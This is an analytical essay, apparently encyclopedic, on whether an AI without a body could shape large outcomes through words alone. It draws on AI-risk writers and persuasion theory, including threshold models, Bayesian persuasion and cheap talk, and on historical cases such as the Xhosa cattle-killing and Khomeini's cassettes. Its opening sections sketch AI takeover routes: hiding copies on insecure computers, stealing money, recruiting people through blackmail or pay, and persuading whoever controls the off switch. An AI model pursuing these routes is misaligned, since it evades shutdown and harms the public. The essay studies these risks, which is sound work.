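# Influence Through Communication Alone: How Far It Can Shape Large Outcomes

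## The argument from human persuaders to an agent without a body

Someone exerts influence through communication alone when they only send words, sounds, images or data, and other people or machines do any physical work that follows. A general who telephones an order does this, and so does a pamphleteer whose readers riot. The subject is old in politics and history, and in the past decade or so it has also become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers on AI risk hold that a capable enough AI could seize power without a body, because people have already come close to doing so with little more than speech. Critics answer that those people had offices, followers and luck, and that a program on a server would start with none of these.

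An early version of the argument appears in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, which discusses minds much more intelligent than any human. Alexander considers the objection that a single superintelligence could do little to humanity, because a single human dropped among lions with no tools gets torn to shreds, even though humans dominate lions. He replies that the lone human has nothing to work with, whereas a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation, both people and machines. His example of working through people is Adolf Hitler, who he says took over a continent using oratory and an understanding of his listeners' prejudices. For machines, he cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous designer of the digital currency Bitcoin, who he says became a multibillionaire by making one post to an internet forum. Alexander argues that a superintelligent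 persuader could do at least as much harm as Hitler, and that a superintelligent programmer with internet access could get at least as far as Nakamoto.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same case in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He thinks an AI could take over using only words, pictures and sounds, though Hollywood has taught people that it would need robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan waged their wars by talking millions of others into fighting. In the path Ord sketches, the AI hides copies of itself on insecure computers, hijacks millions more, steals money through them, and gets human help through blackmail, propaganda or wages. He points out that human criminals have already done all of these things using just the internet.

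Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and told a conference that month that an AI that cannot pull levers can get people to pull them. He said that "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself", as Sara Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (2023). The building is presumably the US Capitol, which a crowd stormed in January 2021. Hinton used the example again in an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post. Stewart had asked why anyone should fear a machine that people can unplug, and Hinton replied that the machine would talk to whoever was in charge of unplugging it. In a passage of his book *Nexus* quoted by the Taipei Times (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that prophets, poets and politicians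 have reshaped societies with language for thousands of years, and that computers are now learning to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most sweeping statement of the argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They argue that being digital isn't much of a limitation, because an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a keyboard, and can get outside help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. They note that crime bosses have run empires from prison. They suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They also mention cases where AI influenced people without aiming to. Users protested when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model with a habit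 of flattery, and hundreds of people turned up for a non-existent Halloween parade because of a language model.

A common objection is that an AI without a robot body can do little harm, especially while it depends on people for electricity and servers. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post on how to answer this objection, passes on Karl von Wendt's reply that if an artificial general intelligence could not change the world without a body, a dictator could not either, because he cannot invade a country on his own.

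The programmer Maciej Cegłowski has a better objection. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that he published on his site Idle Words, he agrees that an AI would begin without a body and would have to talk to people to get what it wants. He takes this as a reason for calm. Suppose that Stephen Hawking, the physicist, who used a wheelchair and could barely move, wants his cat in the cat carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour. He could give up physics and devote his career to feline motivation. If the cat does not want to get in, he still cannot talk it in. Cegłowski adds that the gap in intelligence may itself be an obstacle, because a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. (The obvious reply is that people, unlike cats, understand speech.)

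He gives two more examples for anyone who thinks the problem is Hawking's disability. Albert Einstein could use his arms, but he would have had to resort to brute force, where his intelligence was no help and the cat could resist fairly well. In the 1930s, the Australian army used machine guns against emus and lost.

Another example in the talk is relevant, though Cegłowski aims it at people who warn about AI. Visitors in funny robes come to the door and make an ironclad case that a UFO is on its way. A sensible householder may find no flaw in their argument and still decline to join them, because everything else about them suggests a cult. A person facing a very persuasive machine could use the same defence.

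### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Assembled from their statements, it goes like this:

1. (Precedent) People have produced large outcomes by words.
2. (Credit) The words did the work, and not the speaker's body, standing or allies.
3. (Access) An agent without a body can send the same words.
4. (Skill) Such an agent would be at least as skilled with words as those people were.

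Therefore an agent without a body could produce large outcomes by communication alone.

Everyone on the worried side asserts Precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares give the most support for Access. Alexander argues for Skill, saying that persuasion is a skill, though a different one from proving theorems, and that there is no reason to picture an AI as a clumsy nerd. Hinton adds that the models can learn manipulation from Machiavelli and from every novel ever written. Nobody offers much argument for Credit. Writers imply it through their wording, as Ord does when he attributes three conquerors' power to their use of words.

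But the lower-bound argument depends on Credit, the claim that a speaker's circumstances make little difference. We can write the size of an outcome as *f*(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the speaker's skill and *c* is everything else that helped, such as office, party, money, the mood of the audience and luck. Hitler's career shows that *f* was enormous for his *s* and *c*. A more skilled agent is sure to do at least as well only if its circumstances are at least as favourable or if Credit is true. Without Credit, Hitler's career sets a lower bound only for a superintelligence with circumstances as favourable as his, which included leading a mass party in Germany in the early 1930s.

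The worried side might prefer a weaker reading of Credit, in which standing and allies matter a great deal but a good enough talker can acquire them by talking. Hitler, for example, was unknown in 1919. On this reading the crime boss in his cell is a poor example, because he built his organisation before he went to prison. A better example would be somebody who recruited the gang from the cell.

Cegłowski's cat example challenges both Skill and how the argument uses it. He doubts that intelligence turns into skill at persuasion across a wide gap between minds. He also suggests that past some point more skill has no further effect, so *f* stops rising with *s*, because the listener, here the cat, does not want to go into the carrier.

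The four premises call for different evidence. For precedent, historians can look for large events that followed from a speech, a letter or a scientific paper whose author did none of the physical work. It is much harder to judge how much credit the words deserve, because in any one career their effect is mixed with those of office and luck. One way to separate them is a natural experiment, which uses an accident of history or geography, such as which towns could pick up a radio station, in place of random assignment. Another is to study people who influenced events under a pseudonym or by post, since nobody could defer to a physical presence they had never met. Laboratory experiments in which the person giving orders leaves the room also reduce the role of physical presence. Economic theory has results on when a listener has reason to believe a speaker.

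We can check Access by looking at whether people take requests from AI systems already in use and act on them. We can test Skill directly by comparing how well AI and human persuaders do with the same kind of audience. No such test exists for systems well beyond today's, so for those we have only arguments.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication alone | Influence exerted only by sending words, sounds, images or data, with no physical act beyond sending them | An analyst's letter sets off a run on a bank |
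| Physical capability | The power to move matter or use force directly, through a body, machines, weapons or a laboratory | A sapper blows up a bridge |
| Intermediary | A person or organisation that carries out the physical act a message asks for or prompts | An engineer closes a valve after a phone call |
| Standing | The office, reputation or recognised authority that makes others heed a speaker | A surgeon asks for a scalpel and gets it |
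| Persuasion | Changing beliefs or actions by giving reasons the audience can inspect and reject | A doctor shows a patient the trial results for a drug |
| Manipulation | Changing beliefs or actions by deception or pressure that bypasses such inspection | A caller poses as a grandson in jail and asks for bail money |
| Reach | How many people receive a message and attend to it | Two million people listen to a broadcast |
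| Effect per contact | How far one exposure to a message shifts the average recipient | One leaflet raises the average reader's chance of voting from 50% to 51% |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened had nobody sent the message | Half of the marchers would have marched without the speech |

Communication alone includes hacking as well as talk. A hacker sends only data and needs no one's agreement. Ord's sketch and Alexander's remarks on technology both rely on this. But Hitler and the crowd in Washington are precedents for persuading people, and hacking helps with that mainly by providing money, secrets and false identities.

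*Memetic Judo #2* sorts the people who might act for an AI into four groups: those who do not know they are working for one, such as remote contractors; those who believe it is on their side; victims of blackmail; and those who already want to do harm. The AI's messages change the behavior of some groups much more than others. A terrorist who was already looking for a target might have attacked without them, whereas a contractor would otherwise have spent the day on another job.

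Philosophers disagree about where persuasion stops and manipulation starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. It sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits deception well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since the victim can hardly fail to notice them. That is a reason to include both deception and pressure in the definition.

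The entry also warns that popular accounts of hypnosis and subliminal advertising are almost certainly wildly exaggerated. That warning bears on Alexander's scenario in which a superintelligence discovers a pattern of buzzes and hums that makes anyone who hears it ready to obey. He admits that the idea sounds silly, but adds that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions.

A message's total effect is its reach multiplied by its average effect per contact. Suppose that ten million people hear a broadcast, and that it leads one in 5,000 of them to go to a city square when they would otherwise have stayed at home. The broadcast has put 2,000 people in the square, with an effect per contact far too small to notice in any one listener. In Hinton's other scenario, the machine talks only to the person in charge of the plug, so its effect on that person has to be close to total. Evidence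 about mass audiences may therefore reveal little about persuading that one person, and vice versa. The broadcast's effect is also hard to measure, because an observer can count the crowd but cannot see how many would have come anyway.

### Four routes from words to deeds

Suppose a caller wants a dam operator to open a sluice gate. There are four ways to get the gate opened by telephone, and they require different things of the caller.

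The caller can persuade the operator by explaining that the reservoir is high and the wall is old, and by sharing the inspection figures. This requires the operator's attention and reasons that hold up when checked. Manipulation also works by changing the operator's mind, but it uses forged figures or a panicky voice.

The caller can command. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished command, which says "Doe this" and relies only on the speaker's will as a reason, from counsel, which argues from the benefit to the hearer. A regional director can phone and say "open gate three" without giving an argument because she has standing, backed by an employer who can dismiss the operator. Cases of command are awkward evidence for Credit because the words depend on the speaker's position. Hitler used words to order an army into Poland, but the generals would not have moved a single tank if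 a stranger had sent them the same words. A program could still try to gain standing by posing as somebody's superior, as fraudsters do.

The caller can inform the operator. She says only that a storm upstream has raised the river by two metres, then hangs up, and the operator applies their own rules for the gate. The listener must believe her on one point of fact or be able to check what she offers, and must already have the motive and means to act. Nakamoto's forum post largely fits this category, since it offered a design that other people chose to run for their own purposes. Recipes and blueprints fit it too.

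The caller can also pay the operator, who need not believe in the cause, or even know what it is, as long as he trusts that the money will arrive. The caller does need money, which is why theft comes before recruitment in Ord's sketch. Blackmail is the same kind of bargain, except that the operator opens the gate to avoid a harm. Some of these harms require physical capability. For example, a threat to break the operator's legs requires somebody to do it, or at least an operator who believes that there is somebody. But a caller who has the operator's private letters can publish them online without any physical capability.

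## What theory says words can and cannot do

### Why rulers need little strength of their own

In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asked why subjects mostly obey a king they could overpower. He wrote the essay in about 1552–53. According to Liberty Fund's page on the *Discourse*, copies circulated privately because it was too radical to publish in his lifetime.

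La Boétie argues that a tyrant has only the strength his subjects lend him. They carry out his oppression themselves, and they don't have to attack him to bring him down. Once they stop supporting him, he falls like a statue without its pedestal. In La Boétie's account, the first generation submits to force, and later generations obey willingly out of habit because they have never known anything else. So a tyrant who now needs only words to be obeyed may still depend on violence that someone else used earlier.

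David Hume generalized the claim in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true of even the harshest governments. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead the Praetorian Guard, who did the driving, "like men, by their opinion". Rule by force therefore always depends on some people who are not themselves forced.

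Hume thought that fear alone could not sustain a tyrant's power. One man's physical strength has little reach, and the rest of his power depends on what each subject thinks or presumes the others think. Hume said the same of rewards, since people look to a magistrate for favours only if they already expect him to have authority.

Hume's account answers the objection that an agent without a body could not rule, since the emperor did not hold Rome by his own physical strength. But it also implies that a newcomer would have difficulty, however clever. The opinions that support a government include a belief in its right to rule, which people attach to old institutions and familiar names. Hume grants that wisdom and virtue can give a sovereign great influence, but only if he already has a public position. Without one, he says, virtue has no influence "beyond a narrow sphere". Hume is therefore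 denying Credit, the claim in the argument from human persuaders that their words produced the results.

He does think a class that owns much property can gradually expand its power if the constitution gives it even a small share, as the House of Commons had done in England. Without that share, the class cannot simply claim power, because the public would not stand for it. A newcomer who talked their way into a minor office might also expand their power gradually.

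### Knowing what the others know

Tyrants can last a long time even if mass refusal to obey would bring them down, partly because a person who refuses alone goes to prison. Each subject would refuse if enough others did, but none knows whether the others would.

Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to join in only if others do. He argues that reaching everyone with a message is not enough to solve it. Suppose two colleagues are separated by the crowd on a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. If one of them heard the shout but cannot tell whether the other did, he stays on the bus. If he saw her look up but doubts that she saw him do the same, he may still stay, because she may be unsure whether he heard. They need common knowledge, meaning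 that both know about the invitation, both know that both know, and so on.

Suppose all 1,000 people in a town detest the mayor, and each is willing to march if at least 500 others will. Somebody sends every one of them an unsigned letter that says to march on Saturday at noon. Nobody knows who else got the letter, so everybody stays at home. If somebody instead reads the same message over a loudspeaker in a full market square, the march becomes possible, because everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. The march is still not certain, because in Chwe's model people who share common knowledge may all stay at home if each expects the others to.

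People learned nothing new about the mayor from the loudspeaker, but it changed what they believed about their neighbours. A few words can have an enormous effect in this way. The opening of the Berlin Wall in 1989, after a muddled announcement on live television, seems to be an example.

Chwe finds signs of the mechanism in advertising, social networks and censorship. Popular television programmes charge advertisers more per viewer than obscure ones do, and companies are willing to pay the premium for products that people want more when others buy them. Close-knit groups, where a person's friends know each other, spread news slowly but act together well. Censors crack down hardest on public communication. People in the market square can see what everyone else knows by looking around, so they don't need to think through several layers of "she knows that I know". This answers the usual objection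 that nobody actually reasons that way.

Secrecy therefore limits how far someone can move people with messages. A million private letters do not create common knowledge, however persuasive and well tailored they are. To create it, the sender needs a channel that people know others are watching, and governments, broadcasters and large companies usually control those channels.

### One person's threshold

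People also differ in how many others must join a riot before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) calls this number a person's threshold and works out how much the differences matter. The model applies equally to strikes, adopting new technology and walking out of a dull lecture.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

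If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody will join after seeing only one person riot, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens, even though the crowds differ only by one step in one person's threshold.

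In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is *x* or less, and let *r*(*n*) be the share rioting after *n* rounds. Then *r*(*n* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*n*)), and the riot stops growing where *F*(*r*) = *r*. The same rule gives the outcome for other small changes:

| Crowd | Rioters |
|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2, … 99 | 100 |
| The same, but the person at 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| The original crowd, but the person at 50 moves to 51 | 50 |
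| The crowd with nobody at 1, after a speech lowers every threshold above 0 by one | 100 |

The speech in the last row barely affected anyone, yet it raised the number of rioters from one to 100. Multiplying reach by effect per contact would miss this if we counted only the speech's direct effect on each listener and left out how the listeners then affected each other. The same speech would have left the troublemaker on his own if nobody in the crowd had been at 1 or 2, but a historian who saw the riot would be tempted to credit the speaker with extraordinary powers.

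Steering such a crowd is harder than setting it off. In the crowd with nobody at 1, a private word that lowers one person's threshold by a single step lets the riot spread only if that person is one of the two at 2. The sender would have to know individual thresholds, which people may not know themselves and which a survey of average opinion would not reveal. Opponents of the riot have an easier task, because in the original crowd, persuading any one person to raise their threshold by one step stops the riot when it reaches that person.

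The effect also appears in less artificial crowds. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot until the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. He also drew crowds of 100 at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So more than half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, although all come from the same city and have the same grievances.

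All of this assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people err a little, so that somebody who needs 20 others occasionally joins at 15 or hangs back at 25. When they simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point with exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot fizzled out in the rest. With an average error rate of only 3%, everyone was rioting within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 reached that point within ten rounds, but groups of ten people stayed unpredictable.

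The reason is that in a big crowd somebody will sooner or later fill the gap by accident. This helps a speaker with a mass audience, who can raise general enthusiasm and wait, without having to find the right instigator. It also makes the speaker easier to replace, since a crowd that can start by accident might have started without the speech. (These are calculations on invented crowds. Nobody in either study measured a real person's threshold.)

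### How often a rational listener will act

Many of the people whose help a bodiless agent would need do not care what a crowd is doing. A bank clerk deciding whether to approve an odd transfer, for example, wants to know whether the request is genuine. If the clerk reasons well, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) implies a limit on how often any message can succeed.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a trial. The judge starts out thinking there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law makes him report whatever he finds. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts only when the defendant is guilty, which is 30% of the time.

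The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate test. Suppose the test comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so 30 from each group test positive. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, and she convicts all 60. She knows that only half of them are guilty, and she knows exactly how and why the prosecutor chose the test, but she still has no reason to act differently.

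He cannot get more than 60. A rational person's beliefs can go up or down with the evidence, but before the evidence arrives they must average out to where they started. Call the starting belief *p* and the belief needed for action *t*, with *p* below *t*. If the listener ends up at *t* or higher with probability *q*, those cases alone contribute at least *q* × *t* to the average, and the average is *p*. So *q* × *t* ≤ *p*, which gives

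*q* ≤ *p*/*t*.

For the judge, that is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If she thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, her threshold *t* would be 0.9, and the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of trials (0.3/0.9).

Suppose a stranger emails a laboratory technician, says there is an emergency, and asks her to process an unusual order. She thinks about one such message in 1,000 is honest, so *p* = 0.001. If she acts at even odds, the ceiling is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, or one chance in 500. If she would lose her job over a mistake and wants to be 90% sure, the ceiling is about one in 900. Follow-up emails do not raise the ceiling, because the whole correspondence counts as one piece of evidence. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, makes the same point about a prosecutor who orders more tests after seeing the first results.

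Eloquence does not raise the ceiling either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit to a way of producing evidence does at least as well as in any other communication game, so the ceiling also applies to senders who lie or are exceptionally clever. If we again write the outcome as *f*(*s*, *c*), with *s* for skill and *c* for circumstances, then *p* and *t* both belong to *c*, and skill can get the sender up to *p*/*t* but no further.

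On this view, standing is mostly a high *p*. When the technician's own manager sends the order, the technician may start at 0.95, already past her threshold, so the manager does not have to persuade her. This would explain why fraudsters pose as managers.

The ceiling of one chance in 500 is an average over true and false claims, and it still leaves room for a false request to succeed if it is sent to enough people. If the emergency is real and the stranger can prove it, the technician will act every time. If it is invented, the stranger's chance of persuading her is at most *p*(1 − *t*)/(*t*(1 − *p*)), which here is about one in 1,000. But emails cost little to send, and a false request to a million such technicians could win over about 1,000 of them. The scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares describe needs only a couple of assistants. The sender's difficulty would then be that some of the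 other 999,000 will report the message.

The proof also rests on assumptions that do not always hold for real audiences. One is that sender and listener start with the same belief. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when their beliefs differ, each expects better evidence to pull the other, on average, towards their own view. A technician who wrongly thinks honest emergencies are rare may act more often than *p*/*t* predicts. Another assumption is that the sender cannot change what the listener stands to gain or lose, as a bribe would by lowering *t* without changing *p*. Kamenica treats incentives, such as payments and threats of violence, as a separate way to influence behaviour.

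Above all, the listener has to know how the sender chose the evidence and allow for it. If the prosecutor found a test that always came out positive, a judge who took every result at face value would convict all 100 defendants. People often make this mistake, and much manipulation relies on it. Influence can also fall short of the ceiling, since psychologists find that people often resist sound arguments.

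In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help with persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update rationally. Eric Neyman replied that the bigger challenge is getting an AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes. The ceiling therefore limits honest argument and lies told to careful people, but not lies told to careless people.

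### When talk is free

The prosecutor was legally bound to report his results truthfully, but a stranger can lie in an email. Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker can send it without expense or penalty, whatever the truth is, and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk*, a 2024 MIT lecture by Alexander Wolitzky, explains that there is always a stable outcome in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker therefore has no reason to make any of them informative. If the speaker wants the same action whatever the truth, that is the only stable outcome. A prosecutor free to invent results would call every defendant guilty, so a rational judge would ignore him and acquit them all. By the same reasoning, the technician's chance falls from one in 500 to zero.

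Most speakers and listeners agree about some things but not others. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out what happens in this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a town needs a flood wall, and the right height is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres. A consultant knows the right height. The council wants exactly that height, but the consultant likes big projects and wants one metre more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the wall's height and the height they want.

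The consultant cannot credibly report the exact height. If the council believed exact figures, she would add a metre to each. The council would expect this and subtract a metre, so she would add two. The council can therefore believe only vague statements. In the most informative outcome, she says either "low", meaning below 3 metres, or "high", meaning above, and the council builds to the middle of that range, 1.5 metres or 6.5. If the right height is exactly 3 metres, she would like 4, and both walls are 2.5 metres off. She prefers the low wall when the right height is below 3 metres and the high wall when it is above, so she has nothing to gain by lying.

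| How much extra height the consultant wants | What the council can learn |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Which of five ranges holds the right height: 0–0.4, 0.4–1.6, 1.6–3.6, 3.6–6.4 or 6.4–10 m |
| 1 m | Which of two ranges: 0–3 or 3–10 m |
| 2.5 m or more | Nothing |

Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the consultant's bias. Since she is known to exaggerate upwards, her high claims have to be vaguer than her low ones. This vagueness hurts both her and the council. Before learning the right height, both would prefer the outcome with the most ranges.

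So a sender whose aims differ greatly from the audience's gains little from clever wording if the audience knows those aims, and would gain more by hiding them. There are also ways around the result that need no deception. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which product the buyer chooses, so she can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. A listener with two advisers can also compare their reports and punish both for disagreeing, but this works only if the advisers are separate people, since one person writing under two names would pass the same check.

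People tell the truth and believe each other more than this theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had volunteers play a simple version of the game. As predicted, less information got through when the players' interests diverged. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than the theory predicts. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, report that experiments persistently find such overcommunication. People may hold back from lying because it troubles their conscience or feels risky. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), treats lying without any such restraint and strict honesty as two ends of a scale, with most real speakers somewhere between. A speaker who feels no restraint could exploit listeners, because their trust is based on people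 who find lying harder.

### Recipes

Following a recipe takes much less trust than granting a request, because the listener can test the recipe. If a stranger sends a faster sorting program, the recipient can run it on a test file to see whether it works, whatever the stranger's motives are.

Somebody who sends out a design can also affect far more physical work than they could ever do or supervise. *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), by the economist Paul Romer, treats a technology as a set of instructions for working with raw materials. Only one workshop can use a lathe at a time, and a second lathe costs about as much as the first. But once somebody has paid to work out a set of instructions, any number of people can follow it at once without having to invent it again.

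A recipe does not supply flour, an oven or a baker. Romer grouped a worker's skill with physical tools such as a lathe, because the skill belongs to a person who can be in only one place at a time. Whoever receives instructions must have, or be able to get, the materials, tools and ability to carry them out, and must want the result.

The less a trial costs, the less the recipient has to believe the sender. If a test costs £10 and a working recipe would be worth £100,000, the test is worth running whenever the chance of success is above one in 10,000, and a stranger with *p* = 0.001 is well above that. If the recipe is for a new kind of power station, and the only real test is to build one, the stranger is in the same position as the person who emailed the technician. Somebody with money and a reputation will have to take it up. That person may also build it for a purpose the sender never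 intended, because a sender who has only supplied instructions has no say in how people use them.

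## Speech and prophecy that moved states and peoples

In four well-known cases, a few words came before a very large event, but the speakers differed in standing. Nongqawuse was an unknown girl, Ruhollah Khomeini an exiled cleric with a national following, Günter Schabowski a spokesman for a ruling party, and Mario Draghi the head of a central bank.

### Nongqawuse and the cattle killing

In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about sixteen in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, said she had met two strangers by a river. She said they gave the names of men long dead and told the Xhosa, who had been losing wars and land to the British for decades, to kill all their cattle, stop planting and give up witchcraft. The dead would then rise, and healthy new cattle would replace the old. Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the message.

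Over the next thirteen months the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death, according to the historian Jeff Peires in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987). At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. The Cape government then gave most of their remaining land to white settlers and to its African allies. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) puts the number of cattle killed at 300,000 to 400,000.

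Peires also estimates that at least 85% of Xhosa men took part. In *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986), he bases this figure on the seven chiefdoms that the movement hit hardest, where the number of men fell by 83.4% during 1857. He rounds up because some of those who stayed were also believers. The estimate assumes that everyone who left had believed, although some men who kept their cattle may also have gone hungry.

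Nongqawuse took visitors to the river and showed them dark shapes in the water, which she said were the new people waiting to rise. Some visitors left unconvinced, including Mjuza, who expected his dead father to return but decided she was a fake. But the Xhosa king, Sarhili, believed her and put his authority behind the order to kill cattle. Most Xhosa never met her and had to judge from rumour.

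The prophecy also came with an excuse for failure, because the new cattle would rise only when the last of the old ones was dead. When nothing happened in August 1856, Nongqawuse and Mhlakaza could blame the people who had kept their herds. They explained three more failures the same way before the movement collapsed in May 1857. Meanwhile, believers attacked the cattle and gardens of unbelievers. Some men killed their cattle because relatives threatened them with spears. A councillor named Gxabagxaba said he was killing his to obey the king and did not believe the prophets. The toll therefore reflects persuasion, command and force, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

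Peires considers Sarhili's support crucial, but people were not just following their chiefs. Chief Kama opposed the cattle-killing and lost most of his followers to a nephew who backed it.

An epidemic had also made the Xhosa more receptive to the prophecies. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a ship from Europe in 1853, had killed perhaps 100,000 Xhosa cattle, and no one could stop it. Peires calls it a necessary cause of the movement. The disease never reached Chief Anta's herds in the mountains, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that entirely refused to take part. Chief Feni held out for almost a year but started killing his cattle in April 1857, when they fell ill, even though the prophecies had repeatedly failed by then. But disease alone did not make people believe. The Mfengu, African allies of the Cape Colony, reported losing 90% or more of their cattle in some places,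 and almost all of them refused to kill the rest.

Other historians think Peires gives the disease too much weight. *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited* (Slingers, 2022) reviews their work. Christian Andreas found that losses varied greatly between households, that Peires's figures were unreliable, and that the disease had arrived more than a year before the killing began. Jack Lewis stressed conflict between chiefs and commoners. Helen Bradford objected that historians had treated Nongqawuse as a puppet of her uncle, although she was the only one who could hear the spirits. Slingers himself stresses religion, and points out that chiefs often took advice from diviners in times of unrest. If he is right, Nongqawuse's standing came from the role she took on.

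Sir George Grey, the Cape's governor, blamed the chiefs, saying they were plotting a war. In *The Late Great Plot*, Peires finds that we can learn a lot about Grey from this accusation, but nothing about the Xhosa. He also reports that most Xhosa in the 1980s blamed a plot by Grey. Grey had certainly made things worse before the prophecy by placing British magistrates over the chiefs. He also gained from the famine, since 29,142 Xhosa had registered for work in the colony by the end of 1857.

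An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2025) argues that the Xhosa were culling cattle to stop the disease. Some were, but culling does not explain why the Xhosa also destroyed their corn and left their fields unplanted. People who had kept their grain would have been much less likely to starve, so without any prophecy the Xhosa would probably have lost a great many cattle but avoided a famine on this scale. What would have happened without Nongqawuse in particular is harder to judge, because at least five other prophets gave much the same orders in 1855.

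### Khomeini by cassette and telephone

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the shah of Iran, expelled Ayatollah Khomeini in 1964, and Khomeini spent most of the next fourteen years in Najaf, Iraq. In October 1978 Iraq forced him out, reportedly under pressure from the shah, and he moved to a village near Paris. His aides turned a cottage and its garden there into a media centre with telephones and cassette recorders, according to KSL's *Khomeini launched a revolution from a sleepy French village*. France had far more foreign reporters and better telephone lines than Iraq, so the move was a mistake if the shah wanted to silence him.

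Khomeini said that the shah had to go and that nobody should make a deal with him. Time's *The Ayatullah's Hit Parade* reported that street vendors in Tehran sold his tapes for about $1.25, and that a distributor with the latest one could make $50 a day. Three Western-educated aides translated his daily statements into French or English for reporters, according to a memoir excerpted by Tehran Bureau.

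Khomeini held no office, but he was one of the senior clerics whom Shia Muslims follow on religious law, and he had been famous in Iran since 1963, when his arrest set off riots. The shah had crushed most other organised opposition but had left the mosques in place, so Khomeini's allies could pass on his words in thousands of buildings where people already met every week.

Khomeini's tapes had circulated secretly for years, and the shah had stayed in power. By 1978 the oil boom had faded, the shah had cancer, and his government had begun to relax its repression. The year's unrest began in January, after the shah's side attacked Khomeini in a newspaper article. Protesters came out in the city of Qom, the police shot some of them, and mourning ceremonies for the dead grew into further protests.

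Strikes did as much damage as the marches. Oil workers began walking out in September, and by the end of the year Iran had almost stopped exporting oil. Khomeini encouraged the strikes, but it is unclear whether he caused them. According to Morgana's *'Precarize' and divide* (2021), workers played no role in his political message until late 1978.

The shah left on 16 January 1979, while Khomeini was still in France. Until then Khomeini had acted by communication alone, and an agent without a body could have sent the same tapes. On 1 February he flew home to an enormous crowd, which such an agent could not have done. He was in Tehran ten days later when armed rebels and mutinous air force technicians defeated the Imperial Guard and the army declared itself neutral.

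Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, one of the three aides and later Iran's first president, said that the fate of the revolution had depended on what Khomeini said. This seems too strong a claim about the shah's fall, since the strikes and the shah's illness would have put him in serious trouble anyway. It is more plausible about what came next, because without Khomeini some of the opposition might well have accepted a king with reduced powers, and the clergy would have been less likely to end up running the country.

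### Schabowski's answer

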